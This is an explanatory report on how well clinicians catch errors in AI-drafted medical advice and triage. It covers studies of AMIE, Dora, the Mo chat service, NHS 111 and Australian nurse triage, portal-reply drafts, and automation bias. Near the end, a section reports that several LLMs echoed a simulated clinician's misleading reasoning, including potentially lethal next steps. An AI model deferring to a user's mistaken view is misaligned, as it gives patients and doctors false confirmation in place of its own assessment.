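AMIE also wrote management plans, but neither the patients nor their clinicians saw them. Physicians rated AMIE's plans and the clinicians' plans without knowing who wrote them. They found no significant difference in safety, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. This is some reassurance about the drafts a reviewing clinician would have to check, but only for low-risk patients.

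In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the clinic's staff said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. Research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, so better software might fix much of this. These appointments in Boston went ahead anyway, but at a validation gate the patient's advice would have to wait until a clinician had read the transcript.

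### Phone calls after cataract surgery

Dora, an automated telephone assistant made by the British company Ufonia, makes a narrower triage decision. It rings patients a few weeks after routine cataract surgery and asks about redness, pain, vision problems, floaters (specks drifting across the field of view) and flashing lights. It then recommends discharge from hospital care or further review.

In *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2024) tested Dora with 202 patients at two English hospital trusts. An ophthalmologist listened to each call live, could take over, and decided the patient's care without seeing Dora's decision. This prevents automation bias because the clinician has no machine suggestion to accept, whereas a physician reviewing g-AMIE's work starts from a finished draft.

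Both decisions were available for 195 patients:

| | Ophthalmologist: discharge | Ophthalmologist: review |
|---|---|---|
| Dora: discharge | 113 | 4 |
| Dora: review | 18 | 60 |

Measured against the ophthalmologist's decisions, Dora's sensitivity was 94 percent (60 of 64) and its specificity was 86 percent (113 of 131). Many of the disagreements came from transcription errors or misunderstood answers, especially when a patient said something like "no, yes". Dora was worst at detecting vision problems, identifying only two-thirds of the patients who the ophthalmologist thought had one. Its yes-or-no question left patients little room to describe a subtle change.

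A clinician called back the four patients whom only Dora would have discharged, and none needed further review, so the ophthalmologist's check prevented no known harm in this group. Of the patients whom both would have discharged, 11 later needed an unexpected change in treatment. In most of these cases, a planned eye examination had found mild inflammation that was causing no symptoms, so neither Dora nor the ophthalmologist could have detected it over the phone.

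These results don't show that the check is worthless, because none of the patients had a retinal detachment or a serious infection inside the eye, the complications for which a missed warning could cause someone to lose their sight. The check prevented no harm among the 195 patients, but the true rate of prevented harm could still be as high as about 15 in 1,000. One ophthalmologist judged correctness for each patient, and both of the supervising ophthalmologists were co-authors affiliated with Ufonia.

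In a Dutch study, *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch version of Dora phoned patients one week and four weeks after cataract surgery. A clinician later listened to the recordings without knowing Dora's conclusions. The patients also had their usual care, including a hospital visit at four weeks, which added a physical examination to the comparison.

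At four weeks, Dora picked up every symptom that the clinician heard in the recordings, but it missed four of 98 patients who turned out to need a change in treatment. Three had no symptoms, so a more attentive reviewer of the calls could not have found their inflammation, which the hospital detected by examining their eyes under a microscope. One of the three also had a fragment of the old lens left in the eye. The fourth had double vision that came from the eye that was not operated on.

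Listening to the recording did help at one week. Two patients reported new floaters, but Dora missed their answers and asked again. Both then said no, and Dora recorded no floaters. The clinician could hear what had happened, but someone with only Dora's report would have seen a clear "no". New floaters can be a sign of retinal detachment, so a review screen should let clinicians find this kind of error.

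The Dutch version was also very cautious, flagging 51 of 87 patients at one week, while clinicians who phoned the same patients had a concern about only one. Its 100 percent sensitivity in that comparison is therefore based on one patient, and reviewing everyone Dora flagged would have meant checking more than half of the patients.

In England, Dora now gives the care team a structured report and a "pass" or "fail" recommendation, according to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*. A planned trial will use an LLM to hold the conversation in several languages, while fixed rules still make the triage recommendation and clinicians oversee it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a review of the field, concludes that the English results justify further trials but do not show that Dora can replace routine visits everywhere.

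### A French chat service that checks after sending

The French health insurer Alan, whose members can ask a doctor questions through an app, tried an LLM assistant with a less selected group of patients. In 2024 it began offering some members the assistant, called Mo, which combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-week randomised trial of Mo.

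Mo's messages go straight to the patient. A general practitioner then has 15 minutes to rate each one by clicking one of four icons. The lowest rating hides the message from the patient and requires the doctor to take over. The doctor can also stop Mo at any time. After the conversation, the doctor must read all of it and write to the patient to confirm or correct the advice.

The doctors hid 3 of Mo's 1,265 messages and rated another 45 as poor. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one of the 298 completed conversations, but considered no conversation dangerous overall. Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages harmed nobody. But patients typically replied to a message in about a minute, so they could have acted on one well before a doctor hid it. Fifteen minutes would probably not matter much for the woman with diabetes if a doctor then rang her, but it could matter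 to someone who had just read that another dose of a medicine was safe.

Speed is probably the reason for checking afterwards. Mo typically answered in 12 seconds, while doctors working without it took almost five minutes. Requiring a doctor to approve each message first would remove much of that advantage.

The safety figures depend on the judgment of the same doctors whose supervision is in question, so a dangerous message that a doctor missed would count as a good one. The doctors worked for the service and Alan paid for the study, so an independent rating of the same conversations would be more convincing. The patients were also young (average age 32), and Mo did not handle the 41 percent of conversations that it classed as out of scope, which included insurance questions and signs of mental distress.

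In the randomised part of the trial, Alan offered Mo to 474 patients and gave 452 others only a doctor. Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5) and found the information slightly clearer, but only a fifth of all patients gave a rating. Doctors supervised every conversation with Mo, so the trial cannot show what would have happened without that supervision.

Other services involve clinicians at different stages. At K Health, an American online clinic, a chatbot interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatments, and clinicians then read the transcript and deal with the patient themselves, according to Vedadi and colleagues. Staff monitor every reply from Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contact the patient if a reply is inappropriate, according to Brodeur and colleagues.

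### Nobody removed the reviewer

The studies compared several things, but not the same AI with and without a clinician's check:

| Study | When the clinician checked | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Vedadi and colleagues | Before the message went out | AI and human history-taking, both with review |
| Brodeur and colleagues | During the chat | No comparison group |
| Meinert and colleagues | During the call | Dora's decision and an ophthalmologist's |
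| Wanten and colleagues | After the call | Dora's decision, a reviewer's and usual care |
| Lizée and colleagues | Within 15 minutes of each message | Patients offered the AI and patients given only a doctor |

A more recent randomised study from Google, *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), tested an AI that talks to patients by live video in 120 simulated consultations. The AI came close to primary care physicians on diagnosis and management plans but was weaker on physical examination. The researchers concluded that such systems are safest when they work alongside a doctor, but the study did not test this, because it compared the AI with doctors and other AI systems and not with a supervised version of the same AI.

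A direct trial would have to be large because dangerous errors are uncommon among ordinary patients. Suppose, using invented figures, that one unreviewed conversation in 100 ended in dangerous advice and that clinician review before patients saw the advice halved that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 conversations in each group, roughly ten times as many as in the French trial, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also need independent doctors to judge the advice and a way to find out what happened to the patients, including those harmed by waiting for approval.

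Taking supervision away from patients who now have it raises an ethical problem. A company whose chatbot already answers health questions without review could avoid this by adding a clinician's check for half of the users who agree to take part in a trial.

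## What does telephone triage show about a second check by a clinician?

Clinicians on England's NHS 111 line recheck software-guided triage on a far larger scale than in any trial of AI advice. The line received 19.9 million calls in the year to March 2026, and clinicians or clinical advisers assessed 7.8 million, or 45 percent of those triaged, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). Researchers linked some earlier calls to hospital records and found that clinicians sorted callers better than the software had, but also gave non-urgent advice to more of the people who then went into hospital.

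### One call, two triages

Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage in England*, describe what usually happens after a call handler without clinical training takes a caller through NHS Pathways. About 24 percent of calls go straight to emergency care, 15 percent end with self-care advice, and 8 percent go to a service such as a GP practice, dentist or pharmacy. The remaining calls, about half, pass to a local urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically rings the patient back and repeats the triage.

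The nurse has more information than the physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's drafts, because the nurse conducts a new interview with the patient and can ask, for example, whether a pain has spread. In the services that Sexton and colleagues studied, nurses used a different program, Odyssey, for this interview and then chose one of seven levels of urgency.

Callers whom the NHS Pathways software sends straight to emergency care don't wait for a second check by a clinician, and most callers it marks for self-care don't get one. If the software wrongly recommends self-care, a nurse may never find out. Studies of secondary triage therefore leave out most of the calls that resemble a chatbot telling a sick person to stay at home.

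In *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021) followed 2.77 million calls from adults in Yorkshire and the Humber that had low-urgency outcomes (self-care or a referral to primary or community care). Within 48 hours, 10.5 percent of these callers had gone to an emergency department, and hospitals admitted 37 percent of those who went. These figures don't measure the error rate of NHS Pathways, because clinicians handled some of the calls, some patients will have got worse after the call, and the self-care group includes people who hung up before getting any advice.

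### Nurses lowered three calls in four

*Clinician-led secondary triage in England’s urgent care delivery* (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, 2023) compared the two ratings for 98,946 calls made between April 2019 and October 2020.

| Clinician's change to the first rating | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less urgent | 72,836 | 74% |
| Unchanged | 14,514 | 15% |
| More urgent | 11,596 | 12% |

Many of the changes were large. The software had rated 36,424 callers as needing care within an hour, and clinicians lowered the rating for 92 percent of them. They moved 17 percent of that group down to self-care or no urgency.

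The 12 percent of calls that clinicians made more urgent are the closest evidence in these data of clinicians catching under-triage. Of the 11,263 calls that the software had rated as needing care within 24 hours, clinicians upgraded 1,055 (9 percent) to care within two hours. Calls about chest pain and breathlessness had the highest odds of an upgrade. The 2023 study had no hospital records, so it couldn't show how many of these patients were in danger and how many were upgraded because the nurse was cautious.

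How urgently a call was rated depended heavily on which clinician handled it, even though all the clinicians used the same software. Among the middle half of clinicians, the share of calls rated as needing care within six hours ranged from 38 to 70 percent. After Sexton and colleagues adjusted for symptoms, age, time of day and the service involved, the individual clinician was still by far the strongest predictor of an urgent rating.

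### What happened to the callers next

For the 2025 study, the researchers linked the same 98,946 calls to NHS hospital records. About 21 percent of the patients attended an emergency department or were admitted to hospital within 24 hours of the clinician's triage. The researchers used these visits as a proxy for needing urgent care and measured how well each stage had identified those patients.

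| | NHS Pathways with a call handler | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Callers rated as needing care within 2 hours | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| Share of those who attended an emergency department | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Share of those whom a hospital admitted | 9.2% | 18.0% |
| Sensitivity for admission, 2-hour cut-off | 82% | 45% |
| Specificity for admission, 2-hour cut-off | 30% | 82% |
| Sensitivity for admission, 6-hour cut-off | 94.1% | 81.5% |
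| Sensitivity for emergency attendance, 6-hour cut-off | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Specificity for emergency attendance, 1-hour cut-off | 65.4% | 97.7% |

The two-hour sensitivities and specificities follow from the counts in the paper, and the other figures are the researchers' own.

The clinicians' sensitivity was lower partly because they rated far fewer people as urgent, and a smaller group will usually contain fewer of the patients who end up in hospital. But they were also better at identifying which callers would go to an emergency department. The software's one-hour group contained 36,424 callers, of whom roughly 8,700 went. The clinicians' two-hour group was little more than half that size, at 19,984 callers, but included slightly more who went, at 9,188.

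The clinicians used that skill mainly to lower urgency, so they underrated some patients who needed urgent care. Emergency department staff rated 3,003 of the arrivals as needing immediate or very urgent care. NHS Pathways had rated 159 of these patients (5 percent) as needing same-day care or something less urgent, while the clinicians had rated 493 (16 percent) that way. The clinicians had rated only 23 percent as needing care within an hour, compared with 53 percent for NHS Pathways.

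Hospitals also admitted 1,468 patients whom a clinician had just rated as needing same-day or less urgent care. These patients made up 1.5 percent of all calls but between 18 and 19 percent of admissions. Judging by the six-hour sensitivities, the software had initially rated only about 470 of the admitted patients that low, so clinicians must have lowered the urgency for at least about 1,000 of the 1,468.

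Not all of those 1,000 decisions were mistakes. Of the admitted patients with low ratings, 63 percent went home within a day, and a few had come in for planned treatment. Others may have become worse after the call, or seen a doctor the same day who then sent them to hospital, which is how the system should work. Sexton and colleagues conclude that clinicians generally lowered urgency without risking patients' safety. The figures fit that conclusion for most callers, but the study measured hospital use and the urgency recorded at the hospital, not deaths, lasting injuries or whether a delay had made anyone's illness worse.

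The odds of a low rating followed by admission were about 70 percent higher for calls between midnight and six in the morning than for afternoon calls. They were also higher when the clinician spent less than five minutes on the call, perhaps because some of the software's questions went unanswered. Callers to one provider had more than five times the odds of callers to another. Within the middle 95 percent of clinicians, the highest odds were 16 times the lowest. Patients' characteristics mattered much less. A health service that adds a clinician's check therefore can't assume that every case will get the average clinician's performance.

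### Advice changes who goes to hospital

Emergency attendance is a convenient measure because hospitals record it, but the advice influences whether people attend. In the Yorkshire data, 69 percent of adults whom NHS 111 told to go to an emergency department did so, compared with 8.5 percent of those it referred to primary or community care.

As an invented example using those two rates, suppose a clinician sorts 200 equally ill callers by tossing a coin. Of the 100 told to go to the emergency department, 69 go. Of the 100 told to see a GP, about nine go to the emergency department anyway. Measured against attendance, the coin has a sensitivity of 88 percent (69 of 78) and a specificity of 75 percent (91 of 122), although it contains no medical information.

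The same effect probably makes the clinicians in Sexton and colleagues' comparison look more accurate than they were. They spoke to the patients last, so patients had their advice in mind when deciding where to go. Some of the apparent gain in accuracy may come from this. The effect should be weaker than in the coin example, because a rating of "within two hours" often led to an appointment with the urgent care service rather than a hospital visit. It should also have raised the clinicians' sensitivity, so their lower sensitivity is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the measure.

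Admission is a somewhat better measure because a hospital doctor decides on it, but it still counts only patients who go to hospital. Hospitals admitted 16 percent of the adults who made their own way to an emergency department on NHS 111's advice, and 37 percent of those who came despite advice to use self-care or primary care. People who go against advice have usually decided that they are very ill, and the comparison leaves out the many others who stayed at home, so these figures don't show that NHS 111 sends the healthier callers to hospital.

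### Calls about children

The best evidence that clinicians can safely lower urgency comes from Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*. They analysed 972,221 calls from 2014 to 2017 about children under 16. A nurse, paramedic or other clinical adviser took part in about a quarter of them.

Clinical advisers recommended care at home in 31 percent of their calls, compared with 0.9 percent for call handlers alone. Lewis and colleagues write that advisers were 45 times as likely to do so, but 45 is an odds ratio, and the percentages differ by a factor of about 33. The advisers do not seem to have reassured parents carelessly, because the children they kept at home did not end up in hospital more often. After advice to stay at home, the odds of going to an emergency department were 36 percent lower if a clinician had given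 the advice. Children who went anyway were not clearly more likely to need admission, and admissions by other routes over the following week were less common.

The researchers adjusted for age, sex, deprivation, type of complaint and whether the call came out of hours. But the calls were not randomly assigned, so the clinicians' calls could have differed in ways the records don't capture. Parents also more closely followed advice to stay at home when it came from a clinician. This is useful when the advice is right, but a clinician's mistaken reassurance may keep a sick child at home when a call handler's would not have.

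The Health Foundation, a British charity, found a more mixed result in out-of-hours calls about children in three areas of London. It compared 7,458 calls followed by a GP's review with 2,898 in which NHS 111 advised care at home. In the GP group, 16.2 percent of children went to an emergency department within ten hours, compared with 14.9 percent in the other group, but the children in the GP group had been sicker to begin with. After adjustment, they were about 14 percent less likely to go.

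Almost all of the difference was in visits to minor injury units, which fell by about 68 percent. The charity saw no sign of an effect on major emergency departments. It suggests that a doctor can reassure mildly worried parents, while those who fear something serious go to a major hospital whatever the doctor says. These results were provisional, and they measure where families went rather than whether the GPs were right.

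### Rechecking decisions to send someone to hospital

Other studies looked only at calls already assigned to emergency care at the first stage, so a clinician could do little except lower the urgency. In *Potential for advice from doctors to reduce the number of patients referred*, Anderson and Roland had experienced GPs review call handlers' decisions. National Health Executive reports that, of 1,474 cases, the GPs would have sent 27 percent to an emergency department and 40 percent to an out-of-hours GP clinic. The researchers couldn't assess whether the GPs or the call handlers had been right, so a large drop in referrals could mean that the software was over-cautious or that the GPs were too relaxed.

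An older study by Dale, Williams and colleagues, *Safety of telephone consultation for “non-serious” emergency ambulance service patients*, did try to find out who was right. It used 999 calls from 1998 and 1999 that call takers had put in category C, meaning neither life-threatening nor serious. Nurses and paramedics assessed 635 of the callers by phone with the help of software, and judged that 330 did not need an emergency ambulance. The ambulance service sent one to everybody regardless, so a wrong judgement couldn't delay anyone's care.

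A panel of eight emergency doctors, GPs, nurses and paramedics then reviewed the medical records. For 231 of the 239 patients with enough information, a majority agreed that the patient had not needed an emergency ambulance. For the other eight, the panel either thought that an ambulance should have come within 14 minutes or split evenly. When the panel reviewed these eight again, a majority thought that only two had needed an ambulance that quickly, and did not think that either one's life would have been at risk. Recordings of those two calls suggest that the nurse or paramedic had given the caller the right message but entered the wrong category in the computer.

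This result is reassuring, but only on a narrow question. A patient can need hospital care without needing an ambulance in 14 minutes, and hospitals later admitted almost 10 percent of the patients whom the nurses and paramedics judged not to need an ambulance. Another 91 patients had too few records to review. Most had not gone to an emergency department, so they were probably less ill on average, but Dale and colleagues could not rule out serious harm among them. Finding no life-threatening misjudgement in 239 cases is also statistically compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 80.

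The panel's ratings were not fully reliable either. When its members rated ten cases again, one of the two emergency consultants gave the same answer as before in six cases and the other in four. Doctors also disagreed about how urgently the asthma patient in the Mount Sinai test needed care.

### The Australian nurses who let the advice stand

At healthdirect, Australia's national advice line, a nurse works through the software's questions with the caller, then accepts or changes its recommendation before telling the caller. This is closer to having a clinician check AI advice before it reaches patients. *Audit of the healthdirect nurse triage service outcome "attend the emergency department immediately"* (McKenzie and Shagar, 2023) examined 44,412 calls in which the software had recommended seeing a doctor within 12 hours or going to an emergency department immediately. The calls were about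 stomach pain or limb pain in adults, or vomiting in toddlers.

The software recommended going to the emergency department immediately in 59.4 percent of these calls, and the figure was 58.8 percent after the nurses' review. Nurses lowered only about 3 percent of the emergency recommendations, a figure calculated by subtraction from the audit's table. The smaller number in the audit's text, 118 calls, appears to be a net change. Nurses raised 694 other calls to the emergency department. In a comparable set of calls from 2021, when the software was less cautious, nurses had increased the share of emergency recommendations from 29 to 34 percent.

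Four clinicians also listened to recordings of 200 calls from the later period. In 75 of these, the nurse had upgraded the software's recommendation to the emergency department. The reviewers thought that the software had under-triaged 26 of the 75, and McKenzie and Shagar credit the nurses with correcting all 26. But the auditors had selected those 75 calls because a nurse had upgraded them, so a perfect correction rate was almost certain. The reviewers considered 32 of the 75 upgrades unnecessary.

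Nurse review did less well in another 75 recordings, in which the nurse had not recommended the emergency department but the caller eventually decided to go there. The reviewers judged that the software had under-triaged 13 of these calls, and that 11 were still under-triaged after the nurse's review. Only one remained under-triaged once the callers' own decisions to go to hospital were counted. This sample is also unusual, so 11 out of 13 isn't a general miss rate. The results do suggest that a patient who refuses to be reassured can be a useful safeguard when the nurse and the software agree.

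It isn't clear from this comparison why English clinicians changed 85 percent of ratings and Australian nurses changed so few. The English clinicians may have been more independent because they conducted separate interviews with separate software, while a nurse who has just taken a caller through the program's questions may be more inclined to accept its answer. The Australian nurses may also have had nowhere else to send people, as the reviewers listed the lack of a suitable alternative service as a factor in 55 percent of the upgraded calls. The English figures also leave out calls that went straight to emergency care, while such calls made up most of the Australian sample.

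### From cautious rules to confident chatbots

The first stage of NHS 111 follows fixed, cautious rules, so in most calls a clinician can improve its advice by making it less urgent. The fear with an LLM is that its advice will not be urgent enough, as when ChatGPT Health told the asthma patient to wait a day or two. A clinician checking an LLM's advice would have to notice when a calm recommendation misses a danger, which is a different task from noticing when an alarming one is excessive.

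The English data cover both tasks but measure the second far better. Clinicians raised the urgency of 11,596 calls, so they don't accept every low rating. But the published totals don't show what share of the patients whom the software rated too low were then moved up by clinicians, so we can't use them to estimate how well clinicians catch under-triage. Of the 3,003 sickest arrivals, the software gave 159 a low rating and clinicians gave 493 one. Clinicians could have raised most of the 159 while wrongly lowering hundreds of others, or they could have raised hardly any.

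Copying the arrangement without its cautious first stage also carries a risk. Nurses who routinely downgrade urgent ratings from NHS Pathways are probably right to doubt them, since only about one in five callers rated as needing care within two hours went on to an emergency department. If these nurses brought the same habit to an AI system that raised fewer false alarms, they would downgrade correct recommendations. To judge how far to trust the new system, they would need to know how often it rated callers as too urgent and how often as not urgent enough.

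A reviewer who only reads a transcript also can't talk to the patient, which is the English nurse's main advantage. Having clinicians review a written draft instead of phoning the patient would save them time, but the NHS 111 results would not be evidence that this check works.

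## How many of the AI's mistakes do clinicians catch?

Clinicians who review AI-written advice often miss dangerous errors. In the experiment most like reviewing advice before it reaches patients, 20 primary care doctors missed about two-thirds of the mistakes that researchers had planted in draft replies. Reviewers did better in other studies, especially when the AI had invented something they knew was false.

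### Planted errors in replies to patients

Many American clinics let patients write to their doctor through an online portal, and at some an LLM drafts the doctor's reply. In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment. Twenty doctors each received 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending".

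Four of the drafts contained errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two were triage failures. One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave general information about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis.

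At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed any given error, and only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child. One doctor corrected all four errors. Even so, 90 percent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least 20 percent must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A health service therefore can't assume that a doctor who edits a message has checked its medical content.

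The experiment was small, and no real patient was at risk. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, a higher rate than a good system would produce. Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors became less alert because most of the drafts were fine. If so, they might catch an even smaller share of errors in practice, where errors are rarer.

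Doctors in real clinics have been much less willing to use the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a live trial in which only 2.6 percent of drafts went out with few or no edits, and two others in which staff used 12 and 20 percent of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that clinicians in live trials almost always needed to edit drafts before sending them.

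This is some reassurance that doctors don't approve every draft. But they also rejected drafts for their tone or for being irrelevant, and these trials mainly measured how often staff used the drafts and what they thought of them, not how many dangerous errors they caught. Doctors who ignore a draft also have to write the reply themselves, so a service that relies on doctors ignoring drafts gains little from the AI.

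### Edited replies that keep the AI's judgement

A 2023 experiment suggests that a doctor can rewrite an AI's draft and still adopt its assessment of the case. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 answered 100 made-up questions from cancer patients. Six cancer specialists at a Boston hospital wrote their own replies to patients' messages, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send.

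The specialists rated the unedited drafts 156 times. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 ratings (7 percent) and a risk of death in one. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to make the urgency clear. GPT-4 is now an old model, so 7 percent is not a guide to the drafts that doctors see today.

The effect on the specialists' replies may be longer-lasting. The replies they wrote unaided averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts averaged 169, and the edited drafts averaged 160. The edited drafts were also much closer in content to GPT-4's drafts than to the unaided replies. GPT-4's drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the unaided replies, but less often told the patient to come in or said what the doctor would do next.

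The specialists also agreed with each other more when they worked from drafts. Their agreement score rose from 0.10 to 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors may adopt the model's assessment instead of using the draft to phrase their own. The greater consistency could benefit patients if the draft is right, but if it is wrong, a second doctor who reads the same draft offers less protection than one who starts from the patient's message.

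A newer trial with real patients found no such effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the help of a chatbot called PreA. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors in this trial saw the patients themselves, so they had their own information to work from. The notes would also have looked alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

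### Why a missing fact is harder to spot

Automation bias can lead a clinician to accept a false suggestion or to stop looking for something the machine has missed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews two mammogram experiments that measured these effects separately.

In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, rating 46 percent of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82 percent when the suggestion was right. These figures may not apply to routine screening, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than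 those of systems in clinical use.

In the other experiment, ten breast-screening readers in the NHS examined 60 cases with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39 percent, compared with 71 percent for the same cases without the AI. The missing mark alone apparently made them less likely to see the cancer. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

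Written advice has the same weakness. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that turns consultations into clinical notes, points out that a reviewer can compare a false statement with the transcript but has to remember what should be there to notice an omission. Every sentence about stomach viruses in the drafts for the child with ketoacidosis could have been true, so a reviewer checking only for false statements could have missed what was left out.

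Omissions are also common. According to the rates O'Kane and colleagues cite, AI systems invented 1.47 percent of the sentences in their notes and left out 3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcripts. Of the inventions, 44 percent were rated major, compared with 17 percent of the omissions. That works out to about 6.5 major inventions per 1,000 sentences of notes and 5.8 major omissions per 1,000 sentences of transcript. Transcripts are usually much longer than notes, so major omissions may well outnumber major inventions.

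Reviewers can be very good at removing false statements when they know what happened. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, then took an hour's break and edited an LLM's drafts for the same cases. One draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

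Six other drafts left something out. In 21 of 36 handwritten notes on those cases, the physicians had left out the same item, which suggests that many of the omissions were unimportant. But Song and colleagues do not report how often the physicians restored a missing item when they edited a draft. The catch rate of five out of six therefore covers only one invented treatment, and the physicians who reviewed it had already written up the case themselves.

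O'Kane and colleagues cite an even better result for speech recognition notes, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A clinician who heard the conversation can recognise many transcription mistakes, but a clinician at a validation gate was not part of it.

### Correct alerts that people ignore

Clinicians can also distrust an AI system that is right. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of software that analyzed live emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. When the software detected signs of an arrest, the researchers randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it.

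Dispatchers who got the alert recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1 percent), and dispatchers without it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. Dispatchers with the alert were no faster, either. If they had acted on every alert, they would have recognised all 318 arrests, and an average of 20 seconds sooner.

The dispatchers had some reason to doubt the software, because only 17.8 percent of its alerts were correct. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that treating every alert as real would have increased ambulance dispatches by 2.7 percent. The trial was too small to rule out an improvement of several percentage points. It ended in 2019, and newer software may raise fewer false alarms. Still, the trial shows that adding an accurate detector doesn't necessarily improve its users' decisions.

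Doctors have had similar trouble using a chatbot's correct answers. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but did not test this explanation.

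*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a larger simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions but incorrect advice made them worse than no advice. So clinicians do not consistently trust AI too much or too little. Reviewers often can't tell correct drafts from wrong ones without working through the case again.

### Asking the AI for a second opinion

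A reviewer who is unsure about a draft might suggest an alternative and ask the AI to assess it, but the reviewer's view can change the AI's answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published hospital cases and eight models in 21 configurations. They first asked each model for its diagnoses and recommended next steps, then repeated the question with a simulated clinician's reasoning added. They told the models to do their own analysis.

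When the added reasoning came from an expert, the rate at which the models included the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of this gain probably came from copying, because the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. When the added reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the rate fell by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed.

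The misleading reasoning also included harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of the steps that expert raters thought could lead to a patient's death, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11 percent at its highest reasoning setting. The clinicians were simulated and the cases were difficult diagnoses, so these percentages don't apply directly to triage. But if a doctor wrongly thinks a patient can wait and tells the AI so, and the AI agrees, the doctor could easily mistake this for independent confirmation.

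### The errors that still reach patients

The number of harmful answers left after review depends on how many errors the AI makes, what share of them the reviewers catch, and how many good answers the reviewers make harmful:

**errors reaching patients = errors made × (1 − share caught) + good answers the reviewer spoils**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system drafts 1,000 answers and 30 are dangerous. If clinicians catch 60 percent of these, 12 still reach patients. If the clinicians also make 5 good answers dangerous, 17 dangerous answers reach patients. Review then reduces the number of dangerous answers by 13, although clinicians caught 18.

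Each later row of this table changes one of the invented numbers in the first example:

| Per 1,000 answers | Dangerous drafts | Share caught | Good answers spoiled | Harmful answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 30 | 60% | 5 | 17 |
| Reviewers catch only a third | 30 | 33% | 5 | 25 |
| Reviewers spoil nothing | 30 | 60% | 0 | 12 |
| Safer AI, same reviewers | 5 | 60% | 5 | 7 |

In the last row, the reviewers catch 3 of the 5 dangerous drafts but make 5 good ones harmful, so patients receive 7 harmful answers instead of 5. Review reduces the number of harmful answers only if reviewers catch more errors than they introduce. As an AI system improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch, so they must also introduce fewer for review to remain worthwhile.

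There is evidence that reviewers make some good answers worse. In the g-AMIE trial, physicians' edits lowered the diagnosis rating in more scenarios than they raised it. On the NHS 111 line, clinicians gave low urgency ratings to more of the sickest patients than the software had. In the Seoul study, independent physicians rated the edited notes slightly lower than the LLM's drafts for completeness (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5) and correctness (4.38 against 4.45). The differences were no longer significant when Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first look at a case. The edits also made the notes more concise.

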